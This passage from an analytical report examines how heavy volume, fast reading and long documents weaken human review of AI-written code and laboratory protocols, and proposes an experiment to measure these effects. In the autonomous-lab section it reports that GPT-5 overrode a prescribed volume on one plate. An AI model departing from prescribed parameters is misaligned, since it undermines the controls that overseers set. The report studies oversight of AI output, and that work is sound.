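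Leaving protocols to wait keeps the number of escaped errors at 18, but the queue grows by 15 a week. After eight weeks it holds 120 protocols, or 24 weeks of work, and the reviewers will be under a lot of pressure to read faster. Adding 60 hours a week is also hard, because if each scientist can spare four hours a week, the group needs 15 more scientists.

These results depend on several assumptions:

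- Every protocol has ten errors, whoever or whatever wrote it.
- Reviewers could recognise every error given enough time, and all the errors are equally hard to find.
- One person reads each protocol, doesn't get tired and spends no time writing up errors.
- The group uses every protocol that it releases.

The number of errors matters most. With one-hour reviews, a released protocol would be as good as before only if the language model made no more than about 4.7 errors per protocol. Keeping the weekly total at 18 would require no more than about 1.2. Even that may be too many, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

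The second assumption may exaggerate the harm done by rushing. If reviewers can't recognise three of the ten errors however long they read, the weekly total rises about sixfold, from 28 to 169, rather than more than eightfold, from 18 to 156. The last assumption is often false. A laboratory with bench time for only five experiments a week doesn't need 20 checked protocols, and it can choose five before anyone starts reading.

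### A company that set out to double its output

Programmers have faced this problem. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

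The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company had labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's monthly pull requests by 1.46, but this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

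Whatever caused the increase, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the company's total grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each reviewer's reading probably more than doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

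| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

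A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But the reviewers had twice as many changes to read, and the changes were longer, so it would be surprising if they had read as carefully as before and simply had less to say.

Automated review filled much of the gap. AI reviewers examined about 19 percent of pull requests before the increase and 84 percent by the end, and eventually the company let AI approve some changes. So the company skipped some human checks and probably shortened others, but it also had AI read most of the code, an option the invented research group doesn't have.

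AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. That time includes waiting, so it isn't evidence that reviewers spent 20 percent longer reading. AI-written pull requests also received about 9 percent more human comments, which suggests that reviewers gave them at least as much attention as the others.

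By 2026, the wait for a proper review had still not returned to its earlier level. Among pull requests that got human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the worst point and about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests improved in 2026 mainly because more of them skipped this kind of review.

### Flat revert rates

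At this company, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They also didn't rise as a share of a developer's own pull requests after that developer started using AI. One might expect more reverts if reviewers were letting through many more defects.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a large part of the new code had broken the product in obvious ways, developers would probably have undone more of it. He and colleagues draw a similar conclusion but say they can't rule out other harm to quality.

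A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about escaped defects. A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose developers merge 100 changes, 10 of which have a defect that review missed, and revert 2 of those 10. Volume then rises to 310 changes, 62 of which have a missed defect, and developers revert 6 of those. The revert rate is about 2 percent both times, but the share of changes with an escaped defect has doubled from 10 to 20 percent.

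In that example, developers revert a defective change one time in ten instead of one time in five. This could easily happen when AI makes repairs quicker to write, or when fewer people have read the code and can tell what went wrong. Some defects also don't cause trouble until after the study has ended.

Bug fixes are harder to interpret. He et al. estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer wrote 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as without it, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be for new defects or for old ones that developers finally had time to fix. AI tools also write more consistent titles, which makes their fixes easier for researchers to identify.

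The researchers also ran a more direct test, using what authors did in the week after a change was accepted. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers couldn't link a fix to the particular change it repaired.

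Quality may also really have held up. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the AI tools may have made fewer mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to search a random sample of accepted changes from each period for defects, with equal effort.

### What reviewers report

Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed survey responses from 2,590 more. The survey ran in July and August 2026. People who had reviewed code before AI tools became common answered questions about what had changed:

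| Since AI-assisted writing began | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| It is harder to keep up with the volume of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| I feel pressure to review faster more often | 42% | 13% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| Code is subtly incorrect more often | 40% | 26% |

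The remaining people reported no clear change. Only about 9 percent of the invited developers gave usable responses, and people who were struggling may have been more eager to answer. The interviewees were even less typical, because the researchers mostly chose people with very heavy review loads.

People are poor judges of their own reviewing, as Fregnan's experiment on file order showed. But these reviewers are admitting to a lapse, which is hard to explain as self-flattery. The survey doesn't show how many defects they missed as a result.

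Reviewers who used AI to help them review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded people are more likely to turn to the tools. Still, 78 percent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent said it had made them worse. But 54 percent said AI comments missed some important problems at least half the time, and 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI.

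Reviewers also get less help from authors. In the survey, 49 percent said authors were more often unable to explain their changes than before, while 26 percent said this happened less often. A reviewer who asks why a protocol uses 20 µl may likewise get no explanation if the colleague who requested the protocol didn't choose that volume.

### AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects

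People could be reading less because they have too much to read or because they treat machine-written work differently. Comparing AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects should help separate these explanations, since the same people often review both.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, made this comparison for public projects on GitHub, with 9,616 pull requests by AI agents (here, programs that write and submit a whole change) and 5,574 by people. According to the records, a person took part in reviewing about the same share of each, 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human ones.

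The reviews differed, however. Among pull requests that had a review, people reviewed without AI in 8 percent of those written by agents and 25 percent of those written by people. About 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests. Not counting those instructions and other commands to software, a pull request that a person helped review received about 1.4 human comments if an agent wrote it and 2.4 if a person did.

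Reviewers may leave fewer comments without reading less. A reviewer who tells an agent to correct a dilution may have checked it as carefully as one who explains the mistake to a colleague. The remaining comments include remarks such as "thanks". Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes or measure how many defects reviewers found. They also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read it.

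Studies disagree about how this changes over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the link with experience remained after adjusting for the calendar date and the size of the change, although only 65 percent of reviewers showed it.

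This could be due to growing complacency or to learning. A developer who has used an agent for six months may know which tasks it does well and how to describe them, so its later changes may deserve approval more often. Adjusting for the size of changes doesn't rule out learning, because a 50-line change can be good or bad. Review time also rose 3.5-fold, which suggests a growing queue. *Habituation at the Gate* attributes the pattern to both habit and growing workload.

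*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend across projects. In mid-2025, more than half of accepted agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen almost to the level for human pull requests, about 14 percent. Reviewers could still have become less careful within each review, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

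Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on who counts as a reviewer. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it himself, counting him as an independent reviewer puts the rate of independent review for agents' pull requests above the human rate, while counting him as the author puts it below. A laboratory that wants to know how many of its protocols somebody has checked will also have to decide whether to count this kind of approval.

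Reviewers may also have to know more as the surrounding project grows. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects. About 6.5 percent named code outside the change, for instance to point out that a suitable function already existed. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of the project's code files, which would raise a 6.5 percent share to about 8.6 percent.

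Human pull requests in the same projects had a similar pattern, and the evidence for an extra effect with agents was weak and depended on the statistical model. The pattern therefore seems to be related more to large projects than to machine-written code. The increase may also be partly an artefact of Farrag's automatic method, which missed more than half of the references. After a correction for the method's errors, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.88 to 1.69, which includes 1 (no effect). A larger project also has more code that a reviewer could mention, so more mentions don't prove that the reviewer needed more knowledge to judge the change.

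### Fluent text and trusted sources

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer might read machine-written text less closely because it is fluent or because he trusts the system that wrote it. Fluency could have this effect on a reviewer who doesn't know where the text came from, whereas the effect of trust should depend on his knowing the source.

Experimenters have tested the first by changing only whether code is labelled as AI-written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

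Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent for more complex code, which is the reverse of what over-trust would produce. Their eyes jumped about the same distance, so they didn't seem to skip more or less of the text. However, the researchers highlighted the labelled passages and showed participants the instructions supposedly given to the AI tool, which could have drawn attention for reasons unrelated to trust. They also didn't score the defects that participants found, so the longer looks may not have led to better reviews.

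In a larger experiment with a similar label, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (*Where AI Use Is Normalized*, 2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether to tell the engineer that the author had used AI and whether to present the author as junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, ratings of the author or the number of comments.

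Engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior engineer had written it. If people came to regard a language model as a senior colleague, they might rate its protocols more highly too, though nobody tested that here. The supposed author's seniority changed the ratings but not the number of comments, so it may not affect how many defects people report.

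Butler and colleagues didn't check whether the engineers noticed the AI label. Some did, since 12 percent of the written feedback on labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3 percent on other code. If many others missed it, the experiment would have understated the label's effect. The label also described a person who had used AI, and reviewers might react differently to work a machine did alone.

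Earlier experiments that Butler and colleagues cite mostly found a penalty for AI use. People had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, engineers at a Chinese technology company rated colleagues who used it as less competent, and programmers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-written. In the Chinese study, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools themselves, which gives some reason to expect suspicion to fade as people get used to AI. These experiments offer little evidence that an AI label makes reviewers too trusting.

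These studies can't show whether fluent writing makes errors harder to find, because the code was the same with and without the label. Fluent writing could plausibly have this effect. When people write protocols, untidy formatting and vague steps often go with careless thinking, and a busy reviewer can use them as a warning to slow down. A language model can write a wrong dilution in the same tidy prose as a correct one, so a reviewer who relies on untidiness to decide where to look would get no warning.

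The developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described something similar. Some AI-written changes passed their tests and fixed the immediate problem but caused damage elsewhere that only an expert would foresee. But clear writing also helps reviewers, because they have more time to check a text when they understand it sooner. Among survey respondents, 47 percent said that descriptions of changes now lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20 percent said more often.

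*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how approval decisions differ between human-written and AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of whether reviewers rely too much on automation.

The evidence supports lack of time better than trust in AI as the reason code review became less common. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written and other changes by the same author in the same month were about equally likely to get a human review. If people had skipped reviews because they trusted AI, they should have reviewed the AI-written changes less often. Instead, review became less common for all changes as the volume rose. Newman's respondents also knew that they were being less thorough than they wanted. This fits lack of time, because hurried people usually know they are hurrying, while people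 misled by smooth writing would probably think they had read it properly.

Surveys could therefore miss an effect of fluency completely. To measure it, an experimenter could take a protocol with ten known errors, have a language model rewrite it in smoother prose, and check that every quantity, step and error was still there. Each reviewer would be randomly assigned the original or the rewritten version, a label naming a colleague or a language model as its author, and one hour or four to read it.

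Comparing the two versions would show the effect of fluency, comparing the two labels would show the effect of trust in the source, and comparing the time limits would show the effect of haste. If reviewers missed more errors in the rewritten version only when they had one hour, fluency would mainly be a problem for reviewers who were already short of time.

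## What carries over to laboratory protocols

Evidence on how reading speed and length affect the review of model-written protocols still has to come mostly from software studies, because recent reports from laboratories that run such protocols give little information about how long anyone read them or what the readers missed. The closest measurements of how well scientists check protocols come from peer review, where scientists typically found a third or less of the serious errors that experimenters had planted. Both effects probably run in the same direction for protocols as for software, but the figures from software don't carry over.

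### Laboratories that run model-written protocols

In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria, and scientists carried out the protocols by hand. They tried 44 versions of the first part and 13 of the second. They postponed reactions that needed reagents they didn't have, so somebody must have read the proposals beforehand. But OpenAI doesn't report how long anyone spent reading them, or whether they found any errors.

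Some problems appeared only in the lab, and a reader probably couldn't have found them in the text. The scientists first tested each version once. When they retested the eight best versions of the joining reaction, many had smaller effects. A robot that ran two of the protocols produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did, and OpenAI suggests that the robot's liquid handling, temperature control and imitation of manual technique need improvement.

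In a cloud laboratory, where robots run experiments that users design remotely, software can take over the check before a run. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory. Over six months, the system tested 29,527 recipes for making a protein without living cells, on 480 plates. Software checked each plate's layout, controls, number of repeats and volumes. People mostly prepared and loaded the materials, but they also had to change several stock solutions after results from early repeats on the same plate varied by more than 40 percent.

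Two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. In one case, GPT-5 overrode a prescribed volume to make room for more reagents. In the other, a unit conversion error produced a plate with only glucose and ribose, which made no protein. A biologist who looked at that plate's recipes would probably have noticed that the DNA and cell extract were missing. But at five minutes a plate, reading all 480 would take 40 hours and turn up two flaws, and people tend to miss errors that rare.

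There may have been other flaws. Each plate tested 78 recipes, and a mistake in one could look like a recipe that doesn't work well.

Qiu and colleagues built a robotic laboratory in which a person had to approve each protocol. In their main results, they compare the quality of the drafts but don't report how long reviewers spent reading or what share of errors they missed. One drafting system left the oxygen levels and the schedule for changing the medium out of a protocol for growing retinal cells. We can't tell from the comparison whether a busy scientist would have noticed these gaps before approving the protocol.

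*PRISM* (2026), which describes a system for simulating protocols before robots run them, notes that evaluations of model-generated protocols rely mainly on expert review. Researchers have little information on how many errors those experts miss.

### Errors planted in manuscripts and protocols

Medical journals have tested their reviewers more directly. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to reviewers. *The Peer Review Process* reports that no reviewer found more than five. The 221 who responded found two on average, and 16 percent found none. In a similar test by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and about 7 percent recommended accepting the paper.

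Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested this on a larger scale in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sending 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29 to 33 percent, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Individual reviewers varied a lot. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none in a trial with nine planted errors. This figure appears to come from the same research.

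The three results are similar, but they may understate how well people can check a protocol. A peer reviewer decides whether a paper deserves publication, so after finding two fatal flaws he has little reason to look for a third. Someone checking a protocol may well read more thoroughly, because he needs to find every error that would spoil the experiment. The trials also counted only the errors that reviewers wrote down.

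We also can't learn much about reading speed from these trials, because the experimenters didn't set how long people read. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans recorded how long reviews took in a trial of whether it helps to hide the identities of authors and reviewers, but the time didn't differ between groups, and the papers were ordinary submissions with no planted errors. Planted errors are rare in this field; only two of the 22 randomised trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* used them.

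If a study does not control review time, a low score has at least two explanations. Suppose a reviewer finds 30 percent of the errors. In the search model with τ = 10 minutes, he may be able to recognise every error but have spent only 3.6 minutes on each page, in which case doubling his time would raise the share to 51 percent. Or he may be able to recognise only 30 percent of the errors and have already found them all, in which case more time would not help.

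The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test that used protocols instead of papers. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used. For each one, they wrote three questions that introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. Twelve other experts tried to answer them. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 percent, so most of the twelve got no more than about a third right.

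The experts were diagnosing a failed experiment, and they knew how it had failed. A reviewer reading a protocol before its first run has no such clue. On the other hand, the questions were about practical knowledge that protocols often leave out, such as how to homogenise a sample properly, and some of the mistakes were in how a person carried out a step. A reviewer may do better at finding errors written in the protocol, such as a wrong volume.

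### Lines of code and steps in a protocol

If one protocol step were equivalent to one line of code, a reviewer following a software limit such as 200 lines an hour could read the 120-step example protocol in 36 minutes.

But one protocol step can contain far more than one line of code. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns written protocols into instructions for robots and people. In one case from the paper, a single instruction to add dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers. If each of the 120 steps in the example protocol expanded like that, it would have 2,040 actions, and a reviewer reading 200 an hour would need more than ten hours. The number of steps also depends on the writer, who can number three actions separately or put them in one sentence without changing how much there is to check.

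Knowing the average number of actions in a step wouldn't solve the problem either. "Mix gently" takes a few seconds to read, while a dilution series can take several minutes to work out. No single preparation speed suits all code, let alone protocols. The Aetna teams prepared more than five times as fast as Fagan suggested for operating-system code.

Inspected test procedures resemble laboratory protocols more closely than code does. A test procedure tells a person what to set up, what to do in which order and what result to expect. Like a protocol, it is usually written in ordinary language, and a step can fail because an earlier one left the equipment in the wrong state. The reviewer has to imagine carrying it out. A programmer can run code before anyone reviews it, but it may not be possible to run a test procedure until the system it tests is ready.

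The available data don't cover these documents separately. JPL inspected some, but its chart of length against defects per page combines them with other kinds of document.

### How protocols differ from code

The table gives a judgement on how each difference should change the two effects. These judgements come from reasoning about the work, not from measurements of people reviewing protocols.

| Feature of protocols | Harm from fast reading, compared with code | Harm from length, compared with code |
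|---|---|---|
| Steps vary greatly in size | Same direction, unknown amount | Same direction, unknown amount |
| Later steps depend on materials from earlier ones | Stronger | Stronger |
| Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten | Weaker | Little change |
| Nobody can test the text by running it | Weaker on average | Little change |
| A failed run is slow and expensive | Little change | Little change |
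| Laboratories reuse familiar templates | Weaker if changes are marked | Weaker if changes are marked |

Steps in a protocol depend on each other in a way that lines of code usually don't, because materials run out. A program can read a stored number repeatedly without using it up, but taking 20 µl from a tube leaves 20 µl less for every later step, so each use of a sample depends on all the earlier ones. Programmers can also have their editor list every place a variable appears, whereas a protocol may call the same tube "lysate", "reserve" and "sample A", so the reviewer has to work out from context which steps use it.

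This should make errors that involve distant parts of the text harder to find in protocols than in code, especially for a reviewer in a hurry. Protocols are easier to review in one respect, because their steps mostly follow a single order, while a program can take many paths.

Language models also have trouble with these connections. Li and colleagues took sound protocols and introduced one error into each. The general-purpose model that did best on conflicts between distant steps correctly classified 54 percent of them, compared with 79 percent of wrong values and reagents.

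In the search model, extra time can't replace unwritten knowledge, so the more a protocol relies on knowledge a reviewer lacks, the less the reviewer gains from reading slowly. Slowing from 5 minutes a page to 20 raises the share of errors found by 47 percentage points for a reviewer who could recognise all the errors, but by only 33 points for one who could recognise 70 percent of them. In practice, extra time can make up for some missing knowledge, since a reviewer can use it to look up a concentration or ask a colleague.

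Reviewers also can't settle every doubt by comparing a protocol with a published version. A step can differ from a reference protocol and still be valid, as Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioPRM*, which describes a model that checks protocols step by step. Reviewers usually don't have the results of the experiment yet either. A reviewer who sees a 30-minute incubation where he expected 20 has to know whether the difference matters.

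Protocols have no automatic tests, which probably makes fast reading look less harmful on average. Programmers usually compile and test their code before a colleague reads it, which removes many obvious mistakes. A written protocol reaches the reviewer with its obvious mistakes intact, and a hurried reviewer can find many of them. Hurried reviewers are much more likely to miss errors that take work to find, such as a wrong dilution. If a laboratory adds software that catches wrong units, the errors left for the reviewer will mostly be ones that take work to find. Software checks are still worth having, but they don't make it easier to find the remaining errors in a quick read.

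Several existing checks would miss a wrong dilution in the original protocol. The laboratory system in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) checks that the devices exist and that parameters have permitted values and the right units. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), a second language model compares a robot's commands with the original protocol to find missing steps, changed values and steps in the wrong order. If the original mistakenly tells the scientist to move 5 µl into 50 µl, a robot that does the same will pass.

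A protocol can pass the robot maker's simulator, run without a fault and still spoil every measurement, according to *AEGIS* (2026). For example, a robot with no mechanical problem might touch a sample and then a control that should contain no DNA with the same pipette tip.

Systems that try to judge the biology have improved, but their tests provide little evidence of how well they handle long documents. The model that Shao and colleagues trained flagged 70 percent of the wrong steps in its test set and only 1.6 percent of the correct ones. At that rate, it would raise about two false alarms in a 120-step protocol. But the test protocols averaged 4.4 steps, which is too short to test whether the model can catch errors that depend on comparing distant steps.

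A failed experiment usually wastes more time and work than a failed software test. A programmer may know within minutes that a test has failed. The retinal protocol in Qiu's study changes the medium on day 26, so an error there could waste nearly four weeks of work. But errors in protocols aren't harder to see because of this, so there is no clear reason for review speed or length to have a different effect than in software. The delay may still hurt reviewers' performance in the long run, because they rarely find out promptly, if at all, what they missed.

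A long protocol can take less time to review if most of it follows a familiar template. If 22 of its 24 pages are a standard procedure that the laboratory has run for years, the reviewer can spend most of his time on the two pages that changed. He still has to check how those changes affect the rest of the protocol. Sivakumar and colleagues also look for this check when they score language models on their protocol tasks.

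This advantage disappears if the reviewer doesn't know what has changed. A language model that rewrites the whole procedure could alter a standard wash without marking the change, and a reviewer who knows the usual version may read what he expects to see. Qiu and colleagues' drafting system links its steps to passages in the source article, so a reviewer can at least compare the two.

### Defect counts and errors that ruin experiments

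Most studies of review count all defects together, including minor ones. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75 percent were problems such as uninformative names, missing comments and duplicated code, which make a program harder to understand or change but don't affect its visible function. About 20 percent of the company's findings and 13 percent of the students' could make the program fail, and the rest were false alarms.

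The programmers had already tested the code, which must have removed some of the defects that cause failures. One researcher did most of the classification, but when he was unsure whether a defect affected function, he usually assumed that it did. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite similar results from other studies. In a study by Siy and Votta, 18 percent of findings could cause failures. In an industrial study of document inspections, which are closer to protocol review, only 17 percent of the faults would have carried through into the code.

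A long list of findings can therefore come from a poor review. Here is an invented example with two people who read the same protocol, which has four errors that would ruin the experiment:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording, formatting and naming | 11 | 4 |
| Errors that would ruin the experiment | 1 | 3 |
| Total findings | 12 | 7 |

Reviewer A found more problems, but Reviewer B found three times as many of the errors that matter.

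This also weakens the best estimate of the effect of reading speed. Mäntylä and Lassenius left two sets of PSP data out of their comparison because the developers had reviewed their code before compiling it, and so found many syntax errors. The developers whom Kemerer and Paulk studied also reviewed before compiling, so the gap of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points between slow and fast reviews probably includes many typing mistakes that a compiler would have caught anyway.

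Including typing mistakes could bias the estimate for serious errors in either direction. If typing mistakes are easy to see at any speed, the measured gap is too small. If people catch them mainly by reading slowly, character by character, the gap for serious errors could be smaller than 10 points. NASA's slower inspections did find more major defects, which offers some reassurance, though nobody knows what share they missed.

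The 75 percent figure shouldn't be applied to protocols. Comments and variable names don't change how a program runs, but a scientist acts on a protocol's wording. Li and colleagues include ambiguity among their four kinds of error and give the example of replacing 500 µl of buffer with "an appropriate amount". Such a vague instruction can lead someone to use the wrong amount. The share of findings that could ruin the work may therefore be higher for protocols than for code.

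It is difficult to tell which errors in a protocol would make an experiment fail. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes BioLP-bench, which tests whether language models can find such an error and ignore harmless changes. Four openly available models scored between 12.5 and 25 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports that a specialised biology model scored 63.2 percent on a different test, which links changes in real protocols to their results. These scores are for models rather than human reviewers, and OpenAI reported the second for its own model, but they suggest that a protocol's text often leaves the consequences of a change unclear.

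The total number of defects reviewers find is therefore a poor measure of how many errors they find that would ruin an experiment. A laboratory that wants to know how well its reviewers protect its experiments needs to count those errors separately, and to decide which errors belong in that count before it sees the reviews.

### An experiment on length and reading time

An experimenter could measure both effects in protocols by having each reviewer read four of them, one under each of these conditions:

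| Length | 2.5 minutes per page | 7.5 minutes per page |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pages | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 24 pages | 60 minutes | 3 hours |

Limiting the minutes per page, instead of the total time, separates the effect of length from the effect of speed. If the search model held with A = 1 and τ = 10 minutes, reviewers would find 22 percent of the errors at the faster speed and 53 percent at the slower one, regardless of length. If they found a smaller percentage in 24 pages than in 12 at the same speed, length itself would have an effect.

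The four protocols should be for different experiments, because reviewers would remember the errors if they saw the same experiment twice. Each protocol would need a short and a long version. A computer would randomly assign each reviewer a version and time limit for each experiment, and the order of the experiments. Reviewers would read the protocols on separate days, so that tiredness from one would not affect the next.

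*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used five published papers, with ten deliberate errors added to each. The researchers chose older papers that the trainee doctors were unlikely to have read. The protocols should likewise be unfamiliar to the reviewers but within their field.

Each short version could have eight errors:

- two wrong values or units that are visible in a single line
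- two wrong calculations
- two missing steps or controls
- two conflicts between steps

The long version would contain the same eight errors as the short one, plus eight more in 12 extra pages, so both versions would have the same number of errors per page. The comparison between them would count only the eight shared errors, so a difference in how hard the errors are to find couldn't explain the result.

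The long version's 12 extra pages should go in the middle of the protocol. One conflict could be between steps on pages 4 and 9 of the short version, which would be on pages 4 and 21 of the long one. The other could be between steps two pages apart in the same half, so they stay the same distance apart in both versions. If only the first conflict were harder to find in the long version, distance would be the likely reason. Errors in the first half would also stay on the same pages, while errors in the second half would appear 12 pages later. This would help show whether reviewers pay less attention near the end.

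Some of the errors should be serious enough to ruin the experiment. *LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI systems, had experts plant mistakes that would cause an unambiguous negative result. The same standard would work here, and the experimenter could run the cheaper protocols to check that the planted errors have this effect. Each protocol should also include a few unusual but harmless steps, to show whether reviewers are finding more errors or just questioning more steps.

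After each protocol, the experimenter would show the reviewer the passages containing errors he had missed, mixed with correct passages, and ask which were wrong. If he still couldn't recognise an error, lack of time probably wasn't why he missed it. This would give a rough estimate of A and distinguish between the two explanations that the peer-review trials leave open.

With 60 reviewers, each condition would provide 480 chances to find a shared error. That would give an 80 percent probability of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points between two conditions, or about 18 points for the conflicts alone. These estimates treat every chance as independent, so the real experiment would probably be less precise. The reading would take six hours per reviewer, or 360 hours in total.

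Eight errors in 12 pages is far more than a laboratory would hope to see, and people tend to find a larger share of errors when errors are common. The experiment would therefore be better at comparing review speeds and protocol lengths than at predicting how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary work. Testing rarer errors, with only one in each protocol, would take 480 readings per condition instead of 60 to give reviewers the same 480 chances to find an error.

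## Setting review time and dividing the work

Until somebody runs that experiment, a laboratory has to set review times from rough estimates. Slow reading takes more of reviewers' time, and fast reading leaves more errors to cause problems at the bench, so the best speed is somewhere in between. A formula from software inspection shows what that speed depends on, though its numbers don't apply to protocols.

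### The reading speed that costs least

McCann used his straight line for inspection effectiveness to find the speed that costs a project least. Two costs change with speed:

cost per line = D/R + T × I × m × R

R is the preparation rate in lines per labour hour. The other symbols are:

- D, the review labour factor: the hours of preparation and meeting combined for each hour of preparation
- T, the net cost of a missed defect: the labour hours needed to find and fix it in testing, minus the hours needed to fix it during review
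- I, the number of defects per line
- m, the loss of effectiveness per unit of speed: the share of defects missed for each extra line per hour

The first term is the cost of reading and meeting. In the second, m × R is the share of defects that reviewers miss, so I × m × R is the number missed per line, and multiplying by T gives their cost. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−D/R² + T × I × m = 0

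R* = √(D/(T × I × m))

In McCann's simulated data, D = 4, I = 0.04 and m = 0.00075. A defect takes 20 hours to deal with in testing and 4 in review, so T = 16. The formula gives √(4/0.00048), or 91 lines an hour.

| Lines per labour hour | Reading and meeting, hours per thousand lines | Missed defects, hours per thousand lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| 91 | 44 | 44 | 88 |
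| 200 | 20 | 96 | 116 |
| 300 | 13 | 144 | 157 |

Teams don't have to read at exactly the best rate, since reading at half or twice that speed raises the total by only 25 percent. Larger deviations can waste a lot of labour. McCann calculates that teams reading 600 lines at 300 lines an hour waste about 42 labour hours per inspection.

Because of the square root, the best rate changes less than the costs do. If a missed defect costs four times as much, the best rate halves to 46 lines an hour. If there are a quarter as many defects, it doubles to 183. Reviewers then miss twice the share of defects, so writing with a quarter as many defects only halves the number that escape. In practice they may miss even more, because the formula holds m constant as defects become rare, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets.

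The best rate also depends on D. If reviewers don't meet, D is 1 and the best rate halves, because each hour of reading adds no meeting time.

The exact square-root relationship depends on the straight line. With the search model's curve and τ = 10 minutes, a fourfold increase in the cost of a missed error adds about 14 minutes a page to the best review time, whether that time was originally 5 minutes or 20. Costlier errors justify slower reading in both versions, but the amount of extra time differs.

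### When one error could do great harm

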